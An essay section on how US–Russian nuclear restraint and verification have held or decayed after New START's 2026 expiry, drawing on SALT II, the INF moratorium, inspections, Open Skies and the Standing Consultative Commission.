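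Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (5 February 2026) reported that Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner had worked on the issue with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi, on the margins of talks about Ukraine. One of its sources said both sides would observe the treaty's terms for at least six months while they negotiated a new deal. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed an "understanding" to act responsibly. American officials never publicly confirmed it, and on 17 February Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, said of a tacit deal, "I know of no such agreement" (RFE/RL).

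Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the numerical limits for as long as the United States did. He said he had reason to think Washington was "in no hurry" to abandon them (PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*), but he did not claim to have an American promise, and the United States has made none.

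The six months ran out in August without a new deal. By then Moscow saw no sense in proposing anything further, according to a source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). In November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization formally expressed regret that the status quo had not been preserved, the state outlet Sputnik reported in *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). The joint statement from the Shenzhen summit eight days later contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

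### What the two sides have deployed since

Estimates from early 2026 suggest that neither side has rapidly expanded its deployed forces. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated page, puts deployed strategic warheads at 1,796 for Russia and 1,670 for the United States. Both figures exceed New START's limit of 1,550 partly because they include weapons stored at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.

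This does not fully explain the Russian figure. Of the 1,796 Russian warheads, Kristensen and colleagues assign about 892 to land-based missiles and 704 to submarines, which makes 1,596 before counting any bombers, slightly more than the treaty allows in total. They still judge that Russia appears to be under the limits, and an error of 50 or so would not be unusual in an estimate of this kind. But nobody outside the Russian government can now tell whether the true number is 1,500 or 1,600.

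Missile submarines offer a visible test of whether the United States is still keeping to New START's limits. To comply with the treaty, the Navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each Ohio-class boat. A July 2025 law set aside $62 million to reopen them after 1 March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In October 2026, naval officer Andrea Howard still counted 20 working tubes per boat (Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*). Added warheads would be harder to detect, because a submarine can leave port with more of them on each missile and look no different. Jeffrey Lewis said in February that he would not be surprised if this happened.

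Some Americans want to exceed the limits openly. Charles Richard, a former commander of US nuclear forces, urged the government to start loading stored warheads and reopening missile tubes immediately, according to The Cipher Brief's *After New START, America Weighs a New Nuclear Strategy*. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, defends Trump's refusal to extend and quotes Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, who considered limits from 2010 no longer relevant when one nuclear power (he meant China) was expanding so fast. Weaver (2026), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, adds that Russia has violated at least nine arms-control agreements under Putin. Anyone who accepts that count will have less trust in a Russian promise without inspections.

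### The moratorium on INF-range missiles

After the INF Treaty ended in August 2019, Putin promised that Russia would not station land-based missiles of the banned ranges in any region unless the United States did so first. Western governments put little trust in the promise because they believed Russia already had such a missile, the 9M729. The United States had accused Russia in 2014 of testing it, and Russia denied breaking the treaty. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

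In August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, and blamed American missile deployments. By then Russia may have been breaking it for years. Kristensen and colleagues explain that debris identified in early 2026 showed Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine, supporting reports of its use in 2022 and 2025.

The moratorium lacked most of what had supported the SALT II limits. The United States never made a matching promise, the two sides disagreed about whether the 9M729 fell within the banned ranges, and there was no agreed numerical limit. Lewis sees a similar problem in the New START limits now that the treaty's definitions have lapsed. He considers Russia's Oreshnik missile in Belarus a breach of New START, but Moscow can classify it however it likes.

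### Why governments keep limits they could ignore

Both sides kept to the limits partly because armed forces plan years ahead around the limits they expect. In a public statement in May 1986, Reagan wrote that military planning would need time to move out "from under the shadow of previous assumptions". The sentence also appears in the secret order behind the statement (State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 227*), so it was probably more than a public excuse. The Federation of American Scientists describes the same inertia in 2026, when the United States and Russia had designed their modernisation programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed New START levels.

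Limited resources also encourage restraint. Reagan cited tight budgets in 1986, when Congress was resisting some of his missile programmes and refuelling two old submarines would have taken funds from newer ones. Today the United States is replacing its land-based missiles, bombers and submarines at the same time, and the work is behind schedule. Loading extra warheads on existing missiles would require the same crews and facilities.

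Governments also hold back because they expect rivals to respond in kind, and all the promises described here were conditional. They worry more when the rival looks able to build faster. In 1985 the consensus in Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times, was that Moscow would lead early in any arms race because its missile production lines were already running and it had no Congress to restrain it. In February 2026 Gottemoeller similarly warned senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead in loading warheads if the United States started first.

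How fast each side could move depends on the weapon. The table combines estimates by the Federation of American Scientists and by Kristensen and colleagues.

| Where the weapons would go | United States | Russia | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 available | Hundreds | Days or weeks |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 more, realistically | 200–300 more | Months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more | About 400 more | Up to several years |

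Bombers are the quickest way to deploy more weapons, and New START's counting rule hardly limited this. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (Knox, 2026) estimates that, by all routes combined, each country could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and that deployed forces could double within a few years.

The United States also has its own reason to keep limits without a treaty, which is that a treaty needs the votes of 67 senators. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it declared that further reductions could come only through treaties. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) points out that a president can make a non-binding political commitment, which may need no Senate action. Carter and Reagan could both observe a treaty that the Senate would probably have rejected. However, a president can end such a commitment as easily as he made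 it.

### A repeated game, as an illustration

Game theorists use a simple model to show when restraint can last without a court or a police force. In each period, two rivals decide whether to hold back or to arm. Each gets a payoff of R per period if both hold back, and a lower payoff, P, if both race. A side that arms while its rival holds back gets T, which is higher than R, for the n periods it takes the rival to notice. After that, both race for good. Each side values a payoff one period ahead at d times the same payoff now, where d is less than 1.

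Holding back for ever is then worth R/(1 − d). Cheating is worth [T(1 − dⁿ) + P·dⁿ]/(1 − d), because the cheater gets T for the first n periods and P in every period after that. Holding back is at least as good when

dⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

As an invented example, let T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, so the right-hand side is 0.5. If d = 0.9, restraint survives as long as cheating is detected within 6 periods, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. If d = 0.8, the limit is 3 periods.

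Fear of a faster rival lowers P, the payoff when both sides race. If P falls from 1 to 0, with d = 0.9, restraint can survive 8 periods of undetected cheating instead of 6. Cost and planning inertia lower T, the payoff from cheating. If T is 4 and P stays at 1, restraint can survive 10 periods.

A crisis can weaken restraint in two ways. Leaders who think war may be near care less about payoffs years away, which lowers d. If inspections stop, cheating also takes longer to notice, which raises n. In the example, restraint could hold with a detection delay of up to 6 periods before the crisis but only up to 3 during it, just as the actual delay grows. Losing inspections matters less for launchers, which satellites can count, than for the warheads inside a missile. This is one reason to expect the New START warhead limit to be more fragile than the SALT II ceilings were.

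Real governments are more forgiving than the players in this game. Reagan declared the Soviet Union in violation in 1984 and again in 1985 but kept observing the ceilings until late 1986. Evidence of a violation is also rarely clear-cut. The State Department thought Russia "may have exceeded" the limit by a few warheads in 2024, and a government is unlikely to start an arms race over such a small and uncertain excess.

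### Did the limits restrain anyone?

Even so, the limits may not have changed what either side did. Perhaps neither side wanted more weapons than the ceilings allowed. In that case, the payoff from exceeding the limits (T) was no larger than the payoff from mutual restraint (R), and restraint would have held however slow detection was.

A good deal of evidence suggests that the two sides kept these limits because they had little wish to exceed them. In 1979 the United States had, and planned to have, only 550 land-based launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, while SALT II allowed 820. In 1986 it retired two Poseidon submarines because they were old. Russia's last declaration under New START listed 540 deployed launchers, while the treaty allowed 700. When the Reagan administration wanted a 131st bomber with cruise missiles, which SALT II forbade, it went ahead.

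Sceptics who say the SALT II limits constrained nobody have trouble explaining why Reagan gave up the missile submarine Sam Rayburn in 1985, against the wishes of senators in his own party. Opponents of the treaty also believed that its ceilings would soon require large cuts. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* calculated that further observance would force the United States to dismantle between 1,320 and 2,240 warheads on multiple-warhead missiles by 1991. By its estimate, the Soviet Union would have to dismantle about 558 ballistic missiles, only 112 of them with multiple warheads. Heritage was arguing for an end to unconditional observance and had a reason to stress the burden, but its figures are hard to explain if the limits had no effect.

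The Soviet numbers are stronger evidence that the limits had an effect. Moscow added some 450 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles after 1979 and was still just under both sublimits in 1986. Either Soviet plans happened to end there or the ceilings had some influence on them. Russia's total of 1,549 warheads in 2022 also appears to reflect a ceiling, since analysts believe Russia puts fewer warheads on several types of missile than they could carry, to stay within New START.

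The SALT II arrangement was therefore weaker than its seven years of observance suggest. The ceilings first required a sacrifice from the United States in mid-1985, and it kept to them for 17 months after that. New START's voluntary period has not yet clearly faced the same test, because neither government has announced that it will deploy a weapon the old limits would forbid. Reopening submarine missile tubes would be the closest American equivalent of deploying the 131st bomber. Putin has said that he will reconsider Russia's restraint in 2027.

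## Checking the other side after inspections stop

The United States and Russia have not inspected each other's missile bases since early 2020. Each government still has to judge whether the other is keeping to New START's old limits, using whatever means of checking remain.

Methods of checking the other side differ in how much help they need from the country under observation. A photographic satellite needs almost none, since the other government only has to leave it alone and not hide things from it. A declaration or notification requires officials on the other side to compile accurate information and send it. An inspection requires visas, permission for a foreign aircraft to land, escorts, and a crew ready to open a missile at short notice.

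| Method | What the other side has to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other national technical means | Not interfere, not conceal | Still working |
| Launch notices under a separate 1988 agreement | Send a message before each launch | Continued after the 2023 suspension |
| New START notifications | Send several messages a day | Russia stopped in February 2023, the United States in June |
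| New START data | Hand over full figures twice a year | Last Russian figures date from September 2022 |
| Inspections | Admit foreigners to missile bases | Paused in March 2020, refused in August 2022 |

In general, the methods that needed the least help from the other side lasted longest. The pattern is imperfect, since a pandemic stopped the inspections first, and Russia stopped sending both data and notifications on the same day, although both take little effort to send. The launch notices are the same kind of message as the treaty notifications, and they probably survived because they rest on a different agreement.

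### What an inspection could find

New START allowed 18 inspections a year. Ten were for working missile, submarine and bomber bases, and eight were for places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges, where inspectors checked the locations of spare missiles against the records. At the bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, the hosts first briefed the inspectors on how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, counted its covered warheads and compared the result with the briefing. They could also look up missiles' serial numbers in a shared database to spot any that were undeclared.

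The inspection worked because the hosts had to declare how many warheads each missile carried before they knew which one the inspectors would open. If one missile in ten secretly carried an extra warhead and inspectors opened ten missiles a year at random, the chance of missing every such missile would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the inspectors would catch the cheating within a year about two times in three. If only one missile in twenty carried an extra warhead, they would catch it within a year 40 per cent of the time, and within three years 79 per cent of the time.

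Russia has about 470 deployed land- and sea-based missiles, according to figures in *The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026). One extra warhead on a tenth of them would put Russia about 3 per cent over a ceiling of 1,550 warheads, which would hardly matter militarily. The example slightly overstates what inspectors could detect, because some of the ten visits went to bomber bases. Even so, a small sample could expose quite modest cheating, and a government that knew this had less reason to cheat.

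*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a law journal's chronology, reports that the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications by 1 February 2023. If each country had used its full quota of 18 inspections a year, they would have carried out 324 in nine years, so both must have used almost their whole quota every year until the pandemic. The notifications averaged about six a day.

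### How the checking stopped

The pandemic pause in inspections lasted by agreement until June 2022, when Washington decided not to renew it. On 8 August it gave notice of an inspection, and Russia responded by declaring all its facilities temporarily exempt. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions, but Washington argued that the clause covered a specific problem at a specific site, and Russia had not named one.

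Moscow complained of visa and travel restrictions on its inspectors but never tested the restrictions. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) says Russia last gave notice of an inspection on 25 February 2020.

Russia stopped sending data and notifications in February 2023. In March the United States withheld its own half-yearly data. On 1 June it also stopped sending notifications and missile test recordings, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, and cancelled the standing clearance for their aircraft. It called these steps countermeasures, which are breaches that international law permits a state to commit in order to bring another state back into compliance, but Russia did not resume compliance.

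In its last declaration, Russia reported 759 launchers and bombers, including those not deployed. In May 2023 the United States published its own figures for March, although it had just withheld the full data from Moscow. The United States had 1,419 deployed warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers.

### What satellites can count

A country with good satellites can count most launchers without help. Silos take a long time to build and do not move. Submarines come into port, where their launch tubes are visible from above, and bombers stand on airfields. Missiles carried on trucks are harder to count, so the treaties included rules that made them easier to count by satellite. Under New START, Russia had to base its deployed mobile missiles at declared sites. If it reused the chassis of an old launcher, it had to repaint the surfaces visible from orbit in a different colour or pattern.

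Satellites cannot easily show what is inside a launcher. Lewis counts 550 Chinese launchers for long-range land-based missiles but, following the Pentagon, estimates that only about 400 are loaded. Counting warheads is even harder. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) says that declarations, notifications and inspections supplied information that national technical means could not provide on their own. It also acknowledges that restoring all of them would have left some uncertainty about the exact number of Russian warheads.

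Yet the report's suspicion of a slight Russian excess in 2024 rested on national technical means alone, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. Intelligence agencies can learn something about warheads indirectly. For example, when a missile goes into storage or a submarine enters long maintenance, its warheads drop out of the deployed total. Russia used to report such changes in notifications, but American analysts now have to detect them on their own.

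A treaty's reliance on inspectors depends partly on what it counts. START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so verifiers counted launchers and multiplied. This gave an upper limit that could be well above the real number, but it relied largely on things that satellites could see. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which was more accurate and fairer to a country that had removed some. It also made the treaty depend on visits that either government could stop in a day. Any limit on AI would involve a similar choice between measuring what matters directly and counting what can be seen without inspections.

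Lewis now proposes returning to limits on visible weapons. The United States, Russia and China would each promise to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, with no inspections. All three are already under that number. The White House proposed a short political pledge in late 2009, when START I was about to expire, but Moscow refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could admit foreign inspectors. A pledge that needs no inspectors avoids that problem. Its weakness, which Lewis accepts, is that each side could put more warheads on the missiles it has. The old counting rules would also be a poor fit for China's empty silos.

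### What the estimates look like now

In three consecutive reports, the State Department could not confirm that Russia had kept to the warhead limit, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. Washington no longer has an exact figure and relies on judgement. CBS News reported that in the last of these assessments, from January 2026, the department again estimated that Russia was not significantly over the limit.

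Independent estimates have also become less certain. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that Russia had 1,718 deployed warheads in 2025 and 1,796 in 2026, but Russia did not necessarily deploy 78 more. Kristensen and colleagues used to infer the number of warheads on each kind of missile from the treaty totals, and they could correct wrong estimates when new totals were declared every six months. Those declarations have stopped. Since the invasion of Ukraine, Russia has also cut off foreign access to several websites they used.

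It is unclear whether Russia's SS-18s, Soviet missiles that can each carry ten warheads, are still in service. The table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 40 of them, which account for 400 of its 1,092 warheads on land-based missiles. The last known test flight was in 2013, the youngest missiles are over 30 years old, and the factory that built them is in Ukraine. Their silos look intact, but they would look the same with nothing usable inside. A Russian data declaration could answer the question.

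In March 2026 US Strategic Command put Russia's total stockpile, including warheads in storage and short-range weapons, at about 4,600, the first such American figure in more than three decades. Kristensen and colleagues could match the number for long-range weapons but raised their estimate of short-range ones to come closer to the total. They warn that governments and independent analysts can cite each other in a circle, and that military estimates tend towards the worst case. That danger grows as the declarations both groups could check their estimates against get older.

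### Protecting the satellites

The SALT I rules against interference and deliberate concealment made satellite observation legitimate. Both governments were secretive, and Washington did not publicly admit that it had photographic satellites until 1978, six years after it signed. New START repeated the two rules, and they lapsed with it in February 2026. A 1974 treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests still forbids interference, but only with the means of checking that treaty. The best protection for each side's satellites now is probably that the other side needs its own too.

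The rule against concealment was hardest to apply to telemetry, the stream of measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Listeners with the right antennas can pick it up and work out how much weight the missile lifts and how many warheads it releases. In the 1970s Soviet engineers began to encrypt part of the stream. SALT II prohibited encryption only when it impeded verification, so the two sides could argue about which measurements mattered. American officials were badly placed to win that argument, because naming the measurements they needed would have revealed to Moscow what they could intercept and understand.

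American listening also relied on other countries' territory, so national technical means may need a third country's help even though they need none from the rival. The United States lost its listening posts in Iran to the revolution in early 1979, months before Carter signed SALT II, and senators asked whether it could still verify the treaty.

START I ended the quarrel over telemetry by banning encryption and requiring the two sides to exchange recordings. The treaty needed the recordings because it counted warheads by how many each type of missile could carry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that START I verification relied heavily on telemetry. New START counted actual warheads, so neither side needed telemetry to check the limits, and the treaty required exchanges for at most five launches a year.

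Losing these recordings therefore did little to hinder checks on compliance with the limits, but it matters more for judging new weapons. Russia announced a successful test of its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, in May 2026, and no longer has any treaty duty to share recordings of such tests.

### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's whole territory. These flights needed more cooperation than satellites do, since the host had to admit the aircraft and put its own people on board. But they gave pictures to small countries without satellites, and every member could obtain copies.

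The first Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's breakaway regions and had refused a flight over a military exercise in 2019. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass images to the United States, did not get the assurances it wanted, and left in December 2021. The other members, more than 30 countries and nearly all of them European, stayed in the treaty and continued to fly over one another. They still had the procedures, the trained crews and in some cases their own aircraft, but they lost the right to fly over Russia, the country most of them wanted to watch.

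The United States could leave the Open Skies Treaty without losing much because its satellites could photograph Russia anyway. Rejoining would be harder because the Air Force retired its two Open Skies aircraft in 2021, within a year of the withdrawal. The government would first have to find an aircraft and get its cameras certified.

### How fast a verification habit decays

Two countries that have checked each other for decades have a shared database, counting rules, standard forms for their messages, and inspectors who know their way around the other side's bases. Some of this practice can outlast the agreement that created it.

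The database goes out of date within months. In March 2022 Russia declared 1,474 deployed warheads on 526 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Six months later it declared 75 more deployed warheads than in March, and nobody suggested this was unusual. More than four years have passed since then. The list of serial numbers would still help new inspections get started, but the totals are mostly of historical interest.

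Inspectors' skills last longer, and the best evidence is an earlier gap in inspections. START I expired in December 2009, ending the right to inspect. The first American team under New START reached Russia on 13 April 2011, according to the State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011). Each side then used all 18 of its inspections that year, as *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records, so the 16 months without practice did no visible harm to those skills.

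The present gap is already about five times as long as the one in 2009. Military staff tend to change jobs every few years, so few of the people who carried out the last inspections are likely to be in the same posts, though neither government has published figures. The Federation of American Scientists also reports budget cuts at the State Department and the Energy Department's non-proliferation office, both of which the United States would need to run a new agreement. The 2009 gap may also have been easier to recover from, because the two governments were negotiating a new treaty throughout it and wanted the inspectors back.

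Even that short gap led to a permanent loss of monitoring. American monitors had been stationed outside the Votkinsk missile factory since the INF Treaty, counting missiles as they left. The work was dull, and one inspector recalled that months could go by without a missile to inspect. The Bush administration agreed to end the monitoring when START I expired, and Russia refused when the United States later tried to restore it. The expertise still existed, but Russia did not want the monitors back, and once they had left, it could keep them out without cancelling an existing arrangement.

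Rules for counting survive best because they are written down and take no effort to keep. New START's inspections of working bases combined two kinds of visit from START I. The official *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives about 20 pages to definitions alone, and negotiators could reuse most of that text now. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited deployed warheads without defining them, so the United States counted bomber weapons stored near their aircraft and Russia counted none. But written rules become outdated as weapons change, and New START's rules did not cover some of Russia's newer weapons or any of China's.

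Knowledge of the other side's forces also accumulates. After 15 years of counting Russian mobile missiles in and out of service under START I, the United States was confident enough to accept looser rules on them in New START. It helped that Russia was then adding fewer than ten missiles a year. A fast build-up would make such knowledge obsolete much sooner.

A government can also keep some of its own oversight in place after a treaty ends. When the Senate approved New START, it required the executive branch to report on Russian compliance every year and to certify that American satellites and sensors were good enough to monitor that compliance. Both duties ended with the treaty, as NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn’t* explains. NTI wants Congress to put new reporting requirements into the annual defence bill, which would not need Russia's agreement.

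## Standing commissions, hotlines and incident notices

When a government can no longer send inspectors, it can still ask the other side what it is doing. Some arms-control treaties set up consultative commissions for such questions, and separate agreements set up lines for urgent or routine messages. The message lines mostly lasted through crises, but the commissions had a more mixed record. Both ought to be easy to keep, since neither requires opening missile bases to foreigners.

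### From a question to an answer

American and Soviet negotiators agreed early in SALT that any treaty would cause misunderstandings and that they would need a permanent body to resolve them. They created the Standing Consultative Commission, which first met in Geneva in May 1973. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) describes a small body made up of a commissioner, a deputy and some advisers from each government. In 1976 the Soviet commissioner and the American deputy were both brigadier generals. The commission met at least twice a year, and either commissioner could request an extra session.

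A complaint usually began with an intelligence report. On the American side, officials from the agencies concerned studied the report and decided whether to raise the matter and how to describe it without revealing the satellite or listening post behind it. The commissioner, following instructions the president had approved, gave the other side advance notice and then raised the matter in a closed session. A satisfactory answer often settled it. If a rule proved vague, the two commissioners could draft and sign a clearer one.

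The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) describes several cases from start to finish. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that the Soviet Union was using a radar from its SA-5 anti-aircraft system to track ballistic missiles, which could have been a first step towards a forbidden missile defence. Soviet delegates denied testing any air-defence radar for that purpose and pointed out that the ABM Treaty allowed other radars on a test range for safety purposes. The tracking stopped soon afterwards. In 1978 the commissioners signed a statement on test ranges and the use of air-defence radars there. Moscow never had to admit anything, which probably made it easier to stop.

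Soviet delegates had complaints too. From 1973 American crews put large prefabricated shelters over Minuteman missile silos while they worked on them, and Moscow called this concealment. The Americans answered that the shelters kept the weather out. In 1977 the Americans cut the shelters' size almost by half, but the Soviet side still objected, and in 1979 the Americans stopped using them. In 1976 the Soviet side admitted, before the Americans could bring it up, that it was late in dismantling 41 of 51 old launchers. It promised to finish by 1 June and to send no more replacement submarines to sea trials before then, and it kept both promises.

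The commission's rules barred either side from publishing the proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, called the commission a "silent service" and thought privacy contributed a lot to its success. His predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, explained that delegates could discuss an ambiguous activity without outsiders immediately calling it a violation. Both men were defending their own work to a Senate that was considering SALT II. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Reagan, was more critical, arguing in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* that the Carter administration had settled its complaints by accepting what Moscow had already done.

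The dispute over the SS-19 missile comes closest to supporting Perle. In SALT I, Washington wanted to stop Moscow from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation refused to define "heavy", so the SS-19 broke no agreed rule when it turned out to be bigger than Washington had hoped. The commission discussed the missile for a while, but it could clarify only what the two governments had already agreed, so it left the issue to the SALT II negotiators, who wrote a definition.

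### Meeting through Afghanistan and the walkout

The commission met in the spring of 1980, a few months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. According to Everard's thesis on the commission, *Arms Control Discourse*, it stopped working on procedures for SALT II, but it met again that autumn.

An election disrupted the schedule. The commission's next session was due on 25 March 1981, two months into Reagan's presidency, and Secretary of State Alexander Haig asked Reagan to postpone it until 27 May. Memos in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *SALT (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks)* show that Haig wanted time to decide whether the United States should keep observing the SALT I agreements at all. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected and, according to the White House staff, so did Perle's part of the Pentagon. They argued that a session would be a good place to confront Moscow over Afghanistan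 and its treaty record, so even people who disliked SALT had a use for the commission. Reagan accepted the delay, and the session opened in May.

After that the commission kept to its usual pace. Its 16th session opened in August 1979 and its 31st in July 1986, a little over two a year. Ten weeks after the Soviet walkout from the INF talks in November 1983, a British minister told Parliament that the two sides were regularly discussing compliance in the commission (Hansard, 1984). Moscow had broken off negotiations on missiles in Europe, strategic arms and conventional forces, but it kept attending the commission's meetings, probably out of self-interest. The commission oversaw the ABM Treaty, which Moscow hoped would hold back the missile defence programme Reagan had announced in March 1983.

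The spring session of 1985 produced two written understandings, one of which settled the old question about radars. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985), neither side would fire a strategic missile towards a test range, or launch an interceptor there, while air-defence equipment at the range was operating. If an unidentified aircraft forced a side to break this rule, that side had 30 days to explain.

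The other understanding concerned the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document*, a planning paper for the 29th session, has an item on prepared messages about unexplained nuclear incidents, so officials were working out in advance what they would send. An American official said the two understandings "break no new ground", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. That was fair, and commissions of this kind rarely do. But Everard points out that in December 1985 the administration's public report on Soviet violations repeated the radar charge without mentioning the understanding that was supposed to settle it.

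### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory and facing outwards, because a large radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors. In July 1983 an American satellite found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across some 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory.

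Washington asked for a special session of the commission, but Moscow refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Soviets Open Special SALT Meeting*. At the regular session in September, the Americans called the radar a violation and demanded that Moscow dismantle it. The Soviet delegates replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. American experts found this hard to believe, because the radar faced away from most satellite orbits and worked at an unsuitable frequency.

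Everard argues that the case was ambiguous, because the treaty banned the "deployment" of such radars without defining the word, and this one never became operational. But in an internal note of December 1986, which George Washington University has published, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because of the direction it faced. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation in October 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

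A former Soviet general said that the planners first chose a site further north, where building on permafrost would have cost about a billion roubles, and moved it south to cut the cost to around 350 million. If he was right, Soviet delegates in Geneva could not honestly explain the location without admitting that their government had broken the treaty to save money. Under instructions for a review of the ABM Treaty, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, American delegates were to state their government's position on violations but not negotiate about them. Perle thought the commission was the wrong place for the issue because it existed to clear up ambiguities and, he said, "the problem is violations".

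Everard gives the commission some credit for the eventual outcome. That seems generous, since the Soviet admission about the radar took six years and a new leadership. Shevardnadze said the radar had endangered the ABM Treaty and made Washington wary of signing new treaties, so the pressure came from outside the commission.

The commission continued after the quarrel and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined its work in 1993, and it finished its 55th session in August 1997, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997). It ended when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

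The complaints the commission settled were all ones the accused side could fix cheaply, by turning off a radar, taking down a shelter or finishing some demolition work. Tearing down a ten-storey radar costs much more and cannot be done quietly.

### The missile that Russia said was legal

The dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile was hard to settle from the start. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a ground-launched missile that could fly further than 500 kilometres, which the INF Treaty banned. Either side could take such questions to the treaty's Special Verification Commission, but it had not met since 2003 (Reif, 2016, *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute*). The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, which left the commission with little routine work.

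For two years neither government called a commission meeting about the missile, and senior officials who discussed it elsewhere made no progress. Russia responded by charging that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could also fire cruise missiles, that American target missiles resembled banned ones, and that armed drones amounted to cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Next Steps on U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute*. In October 2016 Washington asked for a session. The commission met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November, with delegations from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also present, according to the U.S. State Department's *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016).

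In early 2017 a senior American officer said that Russia had already begun deploying the missile. The United States did not publicly identify it as the 9M729 until that November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). The commission met once more in December 2017, with no result. Russian officials insisted that the missile's range was no more than 500 kilometres.

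A 2018 Moscow Times article suggested that Russia should prove its 9M729 missile complied with the INF Treaty's range limit, and that Russia and the United States should use the treaty's commission to work out how. Specialists could have learned a lot about the missile's range from its size and fuel load. In January 2019 Russia displayed its launcher and canister near Moscow, but American officials stayed away, saying that a parked missile does not show how far it can fly. The United States left the treaty that August. In 2025 Ukrainian officials told Reuters that one of the 9M729s Russia had fired at their country had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

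An early session, instead of two lost years, might have helped while the missile was still only a test programme. By the end of 2017 a settlement meant that Russia would have to scrap weapons already in the field, which gave it a reason to refuse. The SA-5 case had gone well because Moscow could simply stop what it was doing.

### The session that Russia called off

New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission was a technical body that met regularly and attracted little attention. It last met in Geneva in October 2021. According to BNN Bloomberg, the next session was to start in Cairo on 29 November 2022 because Russia no longer regarded Switzerland as neutral after the Swiss joined the sanctions over Ukraine. Russia postponed the session the day before it was due to start.

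The State Department said that Moscow gave no explanation for postponing the talks but promised to suggest new dates (Lee 2022, *U.S. says Russia abruptly postponed resumption of arms control talks*). Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov cited technical concerns (Bugos 2022, *Russia Delays Meeting on New START*). In its *Statement on the Postponement of the Meeting*, the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian experts, asked both governments to set a new date quickly. They never did, and Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023.

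The two governments could still talk about nuclear weapons. In mid-November 2022, about two weeks before the Cairo session was due, the CIA's director, William Burns, met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara to warn against using nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Russia avoided the Cairo agenda in particular. A main topic there was to be the return of inspectors, as TASS reported, and Washington wanted that much more than Moscow did.

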